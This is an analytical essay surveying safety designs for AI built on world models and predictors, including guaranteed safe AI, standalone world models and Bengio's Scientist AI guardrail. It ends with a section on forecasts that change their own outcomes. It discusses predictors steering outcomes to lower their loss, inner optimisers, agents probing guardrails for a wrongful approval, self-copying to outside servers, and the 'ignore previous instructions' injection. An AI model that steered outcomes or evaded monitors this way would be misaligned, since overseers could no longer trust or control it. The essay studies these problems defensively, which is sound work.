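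Some critics think the world is too complex to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker, because the AI's model might be accurate but unreadable, and because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to consider all the ways a plan could cause harm.

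### From planetary plans to verified software

David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, had earlier sketched a much larger system in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He proposed using it to get humanity through the period in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. AI services would write models of the world, which people would review much as programmers review code. Some of these services would look for trajectories that the current model allows but that would surprise an expert. Others, called elicitors, would help people express their wishes in the model's formal language and look for outcomes that satisfy the stated wishes but that people would hate.

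Reinforcement learning would then search for policies while a verified simulator tested each one against the worst cases the world model allows. A program called a bargaining solver would calculate how much each policy benefits each stakeholder, then select one for which no alternative would benefit one stakeholder without making another worse off. Human representatives would review the result and vote on whether to deploy it. Goals enter through the elicitors and the bargaining, so the world model remains purely descriptive.

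The plan relies on several hypotheses, including that people can fully understand a model that covers enough of the world, and that verifying policies against that model will become feasible. davidad expected that if any of these hypotheses failed, this would become clear before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That seems too optimistic about the model, which can pass every check its reviewers think of and still omit a mechanism that causes harm.

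One reader of the proposal pointed out that the set of models must be wide enough that every dangerous policy proves dangerous in at least one of them, but narrow enough that some useful policy still passes. The reader thought that if such a set can exist, a toy example should be able to demonstrate it, and reported that davidad agreed and planned to produce one. Another commenter called the whole plan far too ambitious and suggested starting with worlds much simpler than ours.

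Dalrymple took a version of the idea to ARIA, whose first programme thesis appeared in early 2024. The programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Showing this was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a system that blocks any output it can't verify.

Both parts of that plan have changed. Dalrymple cancelled the competition for a team to train specialised AI for the programme, and explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary progress would soon supply most of the necessary skills. He had already decided that he would probably choose none of the applicants. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that the £18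 million set aside for machine learning went to software tools for modelling and proof. To show how fast AI is progressing, she cites an AI that rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

The other change was political. Ammann judges that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It starts with cybersecurity, where AI is making attacks easier and formal proof has worked before. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter. Verification used to need too much expert labour to be widely used, but AI could now do much of that work. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration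 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

The tools include a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physics and chance, and a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. Some work outside cybersecurity continues. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library of mathematical models of those chains. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

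The new direction is more likely to produce something useful soon, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is whether anyone can model a society well enough to verify an AI's actions in it. The world model for a firewall can be little more than a list of possible inputs and of what an attacker can do. Success would show that AI can produce proofs cheaply and at scale, but it would be little evidence about whether a society can be modeled that well. Ammann notes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit. Without an agreement, a gatekeeper protects the public only from developers who choose to use one.

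### A model that people can read

In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis (2025) doubts that researchers will solve the full problem of aligning AI agents in time, and proposes building a world model with no agent attached. People would study the model to learn, for example, how to enhance human intelligence or fully interpret neural networks.

The builders would compress a large and varied dataset by looking for the shortest program that reproduces it exactly, with length measured in a language that people can read, such as Python. Hibbard's learner is also biased toward short programs, but Ruthenis expects brevity to make the model legible. The shortest program avoids stating the same fact twice. If ten river gauges all respond to rain in the hills, it will define the rain once and derive all ten readings from it, and a reader will recognise the variable. A program that used a neural network to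 describe the river would be longer, because it would have to list every parameter.

If Python is a clumsy language for describing the universe, the program can begin by defining a better one. Ruthenis argues that the shortest definition will build up the new language in small steps, so a reader can start from familiar terms and follow each step. Reading the whole model would be like understanding a huge codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

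This assumes that the world divides naturally into levels, so that the parts of a system are roughly independent of each other once the higher-level state is known. The ten gauges meet this condition if the rain explains everything their readings have in common. Ruthenis's main evidence is that people already understand the world this way, for example by thinking of a body as made of organs and organs as made of cells. Earlier attempts to make computers learn with symbols mostly failed, but Ruthenis wants only the finished model to be symbolic, and the process that finds it need not be.

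The builders still have to solve three problems. They need a method for learning a high-level concept from low-level data. They need to recognise the same concept in different data, as when a newspaper's front page covers a new event each day. And they need to sort raw data into sets from which a program can learn new concepts. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, another of Ruthenis's posts from September 2025, explains that the first two problems are circular, because solving each requires the solution to the other. The sorting has to remove this circularity, and Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about how to sort the data. The proposal was still entirely theoretical at that point, although Ruthenis thought three to five years might be enough to carry it out.

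Critics in online discussions have questioned whether the shortest model would be readable, since short programs are sometimes harder to understand than long ones. People also can't explain much of what they know, such as the grammar of their own language or a scientist's sense of which experiments are worth doing. One critic guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that an interpretable model would be only as useful as an ordinary AI from four generations earlier.

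Some evidence also suggests that today's networks don't store their knowledge in one place. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an earlier essay that argues for the same goal, discusses an experiment in which researchers changed a language model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as if it were in Rome, but when asked about Rome, it didn't mention the tower. This is evidence against finding a readable model inside an existing network, though it counts less against a process designed to produce one.

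### Leaving people out of the data

A model of the whole world has to include the people and AIs in it, and some critics fear that a simulated agent could influence the real world through the model's outputs. The simplest precaution is to train only on data that contain no agents. Ruthenis's supporters can argue that a model of physics and biology would be enough to design medical treatments, and a model of mathematics enough to prove theorems.

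Such a model can't predict outcomes that depend on what people do. It could predict how high the water will rise if the gates stay shut, but not whether the operator will shut them or whether the villagers will heed a warning. This is a serious limit for a project meant to get the world out of danger. Researchers might use the model to work out how to enhance intelligence, but not to predict how governments, companies or the enhanced people would respond.

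Removing agents from the data is also difficult. River levels below a dam reflect the operators' decisions, so a model with no concept of an operator would have to attribute sudden drops to the river itself. Using only undammed rivers would avoid this problem, but people also choose which rivers to measure, which patients to enrol and which experiments to publish, so most scientific data partly reflect human choices.

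### Who understands the model, and who sets the goal

| | Decision support system | Guaranteed safe AI | Standalone world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people examine | Simulated futures | Specification, assumptions and proof | The model itself |
| What the model covers | Society, including individuals | Whatever the specification refers to | Physics, biology or mathematics, if agents are left out |
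| Who sets the objective | The designers of the tested agent | Ideally the public, by deliberation | Whoever uses the model |
| State of the work | A design on paper | Tools and early applications | Partial theory |

The disagreement about legibility is over how much people can understand. Hibbard expects an advanced AI's model of society to be far beyond human understanding, and compares the task to mentally computing the square root of a billion-digit number, so the testers watch scenes and never read the model. Ruthenis replies, in effect, that nobody has to hold the whole model in mind at once if each step is simple. davidad gives the example of Google's codebase, and says that at least three people have reviewed each of its several billion lines. This shows that an organisation can inspect something too large for any individual. But reviewed code still contains bugs, and a reviewer who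 checks one part may not notice a danger that arises from how several parts interact.

The designs also differ in who controls the objective. In the decision support system, the agent's designers choose it. Hibbard's preferred agent would average the ratings that simulated people give to possible futures, counting everyone equally. Hibbard acknowledges that an owner could just as easily have the agent weight people by how many shares they hold, or serve only one person. The design also requires enough surveillance to predict what each person would think of any outcome, which Hibbard calls "extremely intrusive".

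Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally settle the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation. A written specification helps because outsiders can read it and object. But Ammann treats combining the preferences of people who disagree as an open problem, especially when nobody fully knows those preferences.

Whoever has access to a standalone world model decides how to use it. They could read it for ideas, write a search procedure that plans with it, or train a new agent on it. A model of biology that is good enough to design treatments could also help someone design a pathogen. Ruthenis has asked people with specific ideas for powerful compression algorithms to consider sending those ideas privately, because others could misuse them.

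## Scientist AI: a predictor trained without regard to its effects

Hibbard, Dalrymple and Ruthenis all base safety on something people can inspect, such as a simulated future, a proof or the model itself. Scientist AI relies more on how developers train the predictor. Its designers accept that the predictor will be a neural network nobody can fully interpret, and they try to train it in a way that cannot give it a goal.

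*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed Scientist AI in 2025 without equations. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave a formal version in 2026, with a theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. Bengio, the lead author on both papers, founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build the system.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces the unintended goals of current systems to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate text written by people pursuing their own goals. They then learn by trial and error to do whatever earns a reward, such as a rater's approval. To address the first stage, the 2026 design rewrites the training text so that the predictor has to explain what people say instead of imitating them. To address the second, it bans any reward for the effects of an answer.

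### The 2025 proposal

The 2025 paper argues that an AI needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways to act on the world) to be dangerous as an agent. The proposal keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances to stating probabilities, and tries to remove the goal-directedness.

The system's world model generates theories about causes and effects that could explain the data. As in Hibbard's learner, a theory's score is its fit to the data multiplied by a prior that halves with each extra bit of length. The system's inference machine answers questions by averaging over all the theories, weighted by their scores, instead of keeping only the best.

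Suppose theory B of the reservoir is five bits longer than theory A, so its prior is 32 times smaller, but it makes the recorded floods 64 times as probable. B then gets twice the weight of A. If tonight's flood risk is 0.01 under A and 0.25 under B, the inference machine should output the weighted average, 0.17. Ordinary training often settles on a single explanation that fits well, which makes its answers overconfident.

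Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the average over them. It can train on questions that the world model generates. The paper compares this to Go, where the rules fit on a page of code but playing well takes a large network trained on games generated from those rules. If science is similar, real data are needed only to identify the right theories, and more computing power would then bring the network's answers closer to the one correct probability for each question.

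This depends on finding the good theories. A theory that the world model never generates gets no weight, and practice on the other theories will not reveal that it is missing. The paper suggests including all the theories that human scientists have already published, but better ones could still be missed. It also acknowledges that researchers had tried the necessary methods only on short theories in specialised domains.

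The paper also includes a quicker plan in case dangerous agents are built first. Developers would fine-tune an existing language model to suggest how a request might lead to harm, then use it as a guardrail on other AI systems. The full version requires training a new model from scratch.

### One claim, from source to answer

In the 2026 version, a Predictor, written Q, replaces the inference machine. A second network, the Explainer, proposes individual hidden facts, and sometimes the links between them, instead of complete theories. *AI Safety* uses a company's claim that its product is safe to show how the system treats sources. The example below follows such a claim through the whole system, using invented details and numbers.

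Before training starts, a step that Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualization marks every record as either a communication act or a factual observation. A communication act records that somebody said something, with the source, place and date. For example, if Company X writes on its website, "Our heater is safe," a program rewrites this as "Company X stated on its website on 3 March 2026 that its heater is safe," which is true even if the heater is a fire hazard. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Anything doubtful counts as a communication act.

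The same treatment works for sentences that are neither true nor false. "Hello!" becomes a record that someone said hello. "Torture is wrong" becomes a record that a particular person said torture is wrong, and people can accept that record as true whatever they believe about ethics.

During training, the Explainer has to propose hidden statements that would help explain each record. When the record contains a claim, one of these statements must be the claim itself, which here is "The heater is safe." The Predictor then assigns that statement a probability.

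Suppose it starts at 0.8. Nearly every company with a safe heater would call it safe (0.99), but so would most companies with an unsafe one (0.9). The claim therefore raises the probability only slightly:

0.8 × 0.99 / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.81.

The data also include a temperature reading of 140 °C from the heater's casing, which is twelve times as likely if the heater is unsafe. This reading lowers the heater's probability of being safe to 0.27, but the probability that Company X will call it safe again is still 0.92. A model that had learned only to continue the company's text would therefore call the heater safe with probability 0.92. The interviewer Robert Wiblin describes the aim as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

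Once the system is trained, a shopper asks it whether the heater is safe. The Predictor can answer at once, as a person might from intuition, perhaps with a probability of 0.4. It can also use the Explainer, which might propose the statement "The thermostat is faulty." The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.6. It puts the chance that the heater is safe at 0.05 if the thermostat is faulty and 0.6 if it works, so the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.27. In practice the system would average over several such sets of statements, which it can show to the shopper as its reasoning. The Explainer can't make a statement more probable by proposing it, because the Predictor assigns the probabilities.

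The scaffold then decides whether to release the answer. Its designers have specified a harm H, such as a fatal fire caused by this model of heater. The guardrail uses the Predictor to compare the risk of H if the system releases the answer q with the risk if it gives no answer:

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold)).

Here c is the context and logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), known as the log-odds. If Δ is at least some threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. (Where an answer would affect its own accuracy, the scaffold also has to look for one that stays correct after release.)

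An answer of 0.27 would probably make the shopper return the heater, which lowers the risk, so the scaffold releases it. Suppose someone then asks whether swapping a certain part would let the heater catch fire without triggering its safety switch. If releasing the answer raises the probability of a fatal fire from 0.0010 to 0.0012, Δ is 0.18. This is above an α of 0.1, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

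Because this check uses log-odds, it is much stricter for rare harms than for common ones. An answer that raised a risk from 0.50 to 0.52 would pass with a Δ of only 0.08, even though it would add a hundred times as much probability as the answer about the safety switch. The check also treats refusing to answer as the cautious choice, which is wrong for the reservoir operator, who may flood the valley because she didn't get a forecast. Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis.

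### What the rewriting has to achieve

The rewriting is useful only if the Predictor learns to interpret "The heater is safe" as meaning that the heater is safe. It might instead learn to interpret the sentence as "Well-informed people would call the heater safe." Nearly all of the data are communication acts, so in many fields this second interpretation might explain the data just as well.

Bengio and colleagues reply that facts are compact explanations. One hidden fact about a heater can account for the company's claim, a customer's complaint in another language, a recall notice and a temperature reading, whereas a theory about what people say would have to account for each separately. The phrase also has to fit with its paraphrases, translations and whatever contradicts it. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by asking the same question in factual form and as "Would an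 expert say so?" and checking that the answers differ where they should.

The argument is convincing for heaters, because thermometers and fires provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It is weaker for questions such as whether a new law will reduce crime over thirty years, where most of the evidence is what people have written. The same weakness applies to guardrails, which would have to assess the safety of AI systems more capable than any yet built.

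Developers also have to decide what counts as a measurement. The 140 °C is a factual observation if it comes directly from a sensor log, but another communication act if it comes from a laboratory's press release. A loose rule would let errors into the data as established facts, while a strict one would leave few facts to anchor the meaning of everything else.

Another objection, from a critic in an online forum, is that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what. In the reservoir log, for example, holding the water back looks much safer than it is. Another participant replied that useful assumptions about causes are easy to find, since causes come before effects and people usually describe causes correctly. The 2026 design requires causal models to follow the order of time, and its data would include reports of experiments. If the old operators wrote down why they opened the gates,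 the Predictor could use their explanations to correct for this bias in the log. Where nobody has run the right experiment, the Predictor should remain uncertain, and people or the scaffold would have to run one. A developer whose AI experiments freely might well learn faster than one using this design.

### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep a predictor from learning goals because they earn rewards. Developers using it must not select a predictor for the effects of its answers, whether they observe those effects, predict them or merely want them. This rule covers the training objective, the updates and the choice of which version to keep.

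| Practice | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that users rate highly | No |
| Keep the version whose forecasts proved most accurate after release | No |
| Keep the version with the smallest error on the fixed archive | Yes |
| Train the Predictor to say what would follow if it released a given answer | Yes |
| Add events observed after release to the data for a later training run | Yes, as ordinary records |
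| Have the scaffold withhold an answer because of its likely effects | Yes, under explicit rules that people audit |

One way to enforce the ban is to train the Predictor's explanations of the past on the archive, then derive its forecasts from those explanations. This method also prevents forecast errors from changing the explanations.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. They consider every way of rearranging the future that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in coin tosses that haven't happened yet. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its rearranged version alike.

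The paper's example is a marker that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right along a line. Any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 makes itself true, so the Predictor could steer the marker by choosing among these forecasts. To bring it to +5, the Predictor would have to favour steps to the right at both +3 and −3. But left and right are mirror images in this world, so an invariant Predictor that favours right at +3 must favour left at −3 just as strongly. It therefore can't steer the marker to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer the marker to 0, because that goal is its own mirror image.

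The definition therefore excludes only preferences that break a symmetry. It has no effect where the evidence already determines what will happen, because there are no alternatives to swap. Bengio and colleagues say the property is hard to test from a model's behaviour, and they leave its exact relationship to the plain-language rule for future work.

The rule also covers only one training run at a time. If low risk estimates lead to fires, the next Predictor has to explain those fires but gets no reward for them. But a company that copies its best-selling design and drops the others selects designs by their consequences between runs. This pressure is much weaker than rewarding every answer, because a company makes few such choices.

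### The bound on dangerous predictors

A fully trained Predictor would match the Bayesian posterior, so it is safe if the guardrail works when run with that posterior. Bengio and colleagues offer this as a fallback for readers who doubt the rest of their argument. Their main result concerns the danger from a partly trained Predictor.

They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount, A_safe, compared with a system that answers nothing. They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Two quantities matter:

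- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, among networks with random initial weights.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The dangerous fraction of each band starts at R_shell or less, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The fraction in every band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell after training, and so is the average over bands.

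The bands are needed because training makes accurate Predictors far more common than they are among random networks, as it should. Comparing Predictors with the same loss removes that effect, so C_bad measures only whether training favors dangerous Predictors over equally accurate ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in a trillion Predictors in the worst band is dangerous. If training multiplies that fraction by a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. If training multiplies it by a hundred billion, the limit is one in ten. Once C_bad reaches 1/R_shell, the theorem no longer limits the probability.

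### Whether serious harm takes many errors

The argument for a small R_shell starts from the claim that a Predictor can cause the relevant harms only by making many errors that fit together, or a few very large ones. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harm is severe damage to many initially healthy users. This would probably take months of bad conversations in which the guardrail wrongly approved one reply after another.

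A single mistake by a Predictor can lead to disaster. If it gives the reservoir operator a flood risk of 0.01 when the evidence supports 0.1, the valley could flood in one night. Bengio and colleagues exclude such isolated honest mistakes from their analysis, which covers harms that a Predictor is unlikely to cause by chance. This exclusion limits the result more as AI systems gain power, because a single approval can then do more damage. Approving one request from an AI agent to copy itself to an outside server might be enough to cause a disaster.

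The Predictor's errors could lead to harm even if they aren't coordinated, because a capable agent could search for the ones it needs by proposing thousands of actions until the guardrail wrongly approves a harmful one. The analysis leaves out such adversarial queries, although a guardrail on an untrusted agent would face them constantly.

### How rare dangerous predictors are

To give a sense of scale, the paper supposes that the chatbot's guardrail has to fail on 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of Predictors make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

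0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues stress that these figures are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence makes a large difference to the result. Suppose one Predictor in a million treats flattery as good for distressed people. That mistake could produce all 10,000 wrong approvals, so R_shell would be about one in a million instead of 10^−20,000. With C_bad at 1,000, the limit on the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be 0.001.

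The paper also gives a geometric argument. Picture a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with d directions, of which m matter for the harm. If arrows of a given length point in random directions, the harmful directions account for an average share p = m/d of the squared length. If danger requires a larger share v, the fraction of dangerous Predictors is at most

exp[ −(d/2) · ( p ln(p/v) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − v)) ) ].

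The formula printed in the paper mistakenly swaps p and v. With m = 2, d = 2,000 and v = 0.01, it gives an upper limit of 8 × 10^−7, but the true fraction is 4 × 10^−5. The corrected limit still shrinks exponentially as d grows. The table uses the corrected formula with 1 percent of directions harmful and a danger threshold of 5 percent.

| Independent directions (d) | Harmful directions (m) | Limit on the dangerous fraction |
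|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10^−5371 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 × 10^−54 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 × 10^−6 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.29 |

A neural network uses the same weights to answer every question, so a change that affects one answer usually affects many others. The number of independent directions, d, could therefore be far smaller than the astronomical number of possible questions, and nobody knows how small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate could fail if the network can vary in the directions of harmful errors without much effect on its loss.

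### Whether training favours them

The most serious objection is that although a random network has no plans, training might build an inner optimiser, a part of the network that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. A reader commenting on the online essay *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* pointed out that developers make predictors by fitting them to past observations, which doesn't require an agent. The reply was that the best-fitting model may still be a consequentialist, meaning a system that selects its outputs for their results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

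Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on where the errors come from. An inner optimiser still has to produce a long series of errors that allow the harm, and the objective penalises errors. Training doesn't reward the harm itself, so it doesn't directly favour networks that would cause it. The Explainer's statements would also reveal an optimiser that reasoned openly about its plan, though the designers concede that a network may hold beliefs it can't put into words.

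This reply addresses the worry about direct rewards better than the worry about inner optimisers. An inner optimiser is a single cause that could produce thousands of matching errors, so counting the errors no longer shows that such an optimiser is rare. The penalty for those errors may also be tiny. Although the design requires a fixed share of training questions to concern harm, an optimiser that erred on only a few thousand of the many billions of possible questions would have nearly the same loss as an honest Predictor. If building general-purpose search is a good way to lower the loss, training would make networks with such search more common, and C_bad could be very large. Bengio and colleagues accept that training could favour dangerous networks indirectly, through features such as capability or coherence, but they conjecture that the effect would be small.

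Neither quantity can be computed directly, so the paper proposes training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Researchers could also check whether anything the training algorithm responds to, such as the gradients, predicts which networks are dangerous. Finding many dangerous networks would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it, because the search might have missed them. R_shell describes random networks, which almost never perform as well as trained ones, so researchers can't estimate the fraction at low losses just by drawing random networks and counting. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics.

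### What lies outside the proof

The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimates. If the heater gives off a toxic gas that nobody has studied, even a perfect Predictor will miss the danger, and the guardrail will release answers that encourage people to buy it. Such a Predictor still counts as safe under the definition. The same is true if someone chose the prior or the data to produce a harmful posterior.

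Small risks can also add up. Suppose the probability of a fatal fire starts at 0.001 and the scaffold releases 50 answers, each of which raises the log-odds by just under 0.1. Every answer passes the check, but if the increases add up, the probability rises to about 0.13. The paper therefore assumes separately that the posterior's guardrail keeps the total risk within A_safe. It suggests giving the system a fixed risk budget to spread over its answers, and leaves the details to future work.

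The proof doesn't cover misuse either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that people could use a Scientist AI to design weapons or propaganda. They could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answers. The 2025 paper proposes a second Scientist AI as a guardrail against this, which must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. It says laws and international treaties are also necessary.

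*AI Safety* describes a less drastic arrangement that includes an agent. If a scaffold proposed installing a software patch, for instance, the Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the fault, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness. The article recommends other protections alongside the Predictor, including limited permissions, independent checks, human approval and monitoring that the agent can't detect. The theorem doesn't cover these combined systems or several Predictors that influence one another. Two guardrails trained on the same data might well miss the same problems.

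The rewriting step may help against a common attack in which someone hides instructions to an AI inside a document. The Predictor would receive "ignore previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words, rather than as an instruction to follow. An attacker could instead try to trick the program that does the rewriting.

### What existed by late 2026

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It specifies the rewriting step only as a list of requirements, and *AI Safety* likewise refers to Scientist AI's "design requirements". The obvious tool for rewriting billions of documents is an existing language model, but its mistakes and habits could enter the data. The Predictor itself is not supposed to start from an existing language model, so a full version would need its own very large training run.

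LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The system will first serve as a guardrail that estimates whether the actions of AI systems such as Claude and Gemini could cause harm, and blocks the riskiest ones.

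If those products follow the quicker plan from 2025, they will be fine-tuned versions of existing language models. Experiments with them could show whether the method predicts harm better than current guardrails do, and Bengio and colleagues say such experiments could provide evidence about the method's safety and accuracy. But the experiments would not test the theorem, because the models would already have learned to imitate people, and perhaps to please them, before LawZero's training began.

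## Predictions that change what they predict

If a flood forecast leads a reservoir operator to open the gates, the valley stays dry and the forecast looks wrong. Researchers call a prediction performative when announcing it changes the probability of the event. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model, release it, and find that the release has changed the data. Some predictions are meant to change the outcome. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a collision alarm, which prevents the crash it predicts when the driver brakes in time. Performative prediction is difficult for a predictor without goals because the evidence may no longer determine a single correct answer.

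### Answers that stay correct

An answer p is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have heard it:

P(event | answer p announced) = p.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and a high one brings in money and effort. If the oracle announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the chance of success becomes the number announced. The 0.8 answer is unstable, because a forecaster who started slightly above it and kept correcting the number to match the resulting chance would end up at 0.9, while one who started slightly below it would end up at 0.1. All three answers are accurate, and no further evidence about the startup would show which one to give.

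Other questions have no self-consistent answer, as in the case of the reservoir operator with a village in the valley. If the forecast is 0.1, she releases the water and the true risk is 0. If the forecast is 0, she holds the water and the true risk is 0.1. No other number works, because she switches suddenly from holding to releasing at 0.05. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that correct public predictions can exist. The theorem requires the outcome to respond continuously to the announcement. If the operator became gradually more likely to release the water as the forecast rose, some forecast between 0 and 0.1 would be self-consistent.

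### Why accuracy rewards steering

Suppose developers score the founder's oracle by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For a self-consistent answer p, the expected loss is −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

| Announced chance of success | True chance afterwards | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 |

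An oracle scored on outcomes does better with 0.1 or 0.9 than with 0.8, because the startup's outcome is then easier to predict. The expected score is the same for 0.1 and 0.9, so it doesn't favor a startup that will probably succeed over one that will probably fail.

This incentive exists because the world is uncertain. If nothing happened by chance and the oracle could predict every outcome, every self-consistent answer would be 0 or 1. All of these answers would have zero loss, so the oracle could not lower its loss by steering from one to another.

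The incentive can also favour false answers, as it did for the oracle that overstated the flood risk to get the gates opened. Heitzig gives a curve for how the startup's chances respond to each announcement. On that curve, the oracle gets its lowest expected loss, about 0.232, by announcing 0.975, although the true chance after that announcement is only 0.944.

A predictor trained on a fixed archive can't lower its loss by influencing the outcomes it predicts, but a small change in the training method can restore the incentive to do so. Krueger and colleagues built a simple test in which a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The intended answer is zero for both. However, if the learner's prediction for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the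 current round but eliminates the first number's variance in the next.

Ordinary gradient training passed the test, because each update responds only to the current error. Population-based training often failed. This method trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, so it can select learners that made their own later data easier to predict. In a simulated news service, population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

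*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that a model trained only on historical data might also generalise badly. It could learn to minimise error in general and then, once in use, detect that its answers affect its error.

### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster's expected score is highest only when she reports exactly what she believes. Log loss and squared error are strictly proper when lower loss counts as a higher score. The guarantee assumes that the report doesn't influence the event.

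Without that assumption, it fails in many cases. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where exactly one answer is self-consistent but another answer scores better. If the world's reaction is a smooth function drawn at random, the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent.

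The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has. Suppose that raising the announced probability by one point changes the true probability by at most L points. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the best-scoring answer p then obeys

|p − true probability| ≤ L · |p − ½|.

For example, an event's true probability might rise in a straight line with the forecast, with slope L, and equal the forecast only at 0.7. If L is 0.2, the best-scoring forecast is 0.77, and the true probability is then 0.71. If L is 0.4, the best-scoring forecast is 1, although the true probability is then only 0.82.

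Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds the same exaggeration when events move towards the forecast. When extreme forecasts make the predicted outcome less likely, as when supporters stay home on election day because their candidate seems certain to win, the best-scoring forecasts are too cautious.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the error as small as they like, but only with scoring rules that penalize mistakes very unevenly across the range of probabilities. To keep the error below 0.01 when L is 1, their rule penalizes a small mistake near a probability of 2/3 about 130,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. They prove that the penalties under any rule with such a guarantee become exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks. A model trained this way might learn very little about the part of the range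 where penalties are light. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

Even the special rules give the system an incentive to favor some self-consistent answers over others, because the highest or the lowest always scores best. The founder would therefore get a prediction close to 0.1 or 0.9, and never 0.8.

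Repeated retraining avoids this reward. Developers announce a forecast, record how often the event then happens, fit the next forecast to that frequency as if it were fixed, and repeat. Under suitable conditions the forecasts settle on a self-consistent answer, but which one they reach depends on the first forecast. On Heitzig's curve, a first forecast of 0.79 leads to 0.1, and one of 0.81 leads to 0.9. The method also needs many similar events, whereas the founder is launching only one company.

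Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee and penalising misreports that an audit uncovers. Because the fee is fixed, it gives a human expert no reason to steer the outcome. Chan concedes that it is unclear how to penalise an algorithm this way, and that the auditor would need some idea of the true probability.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

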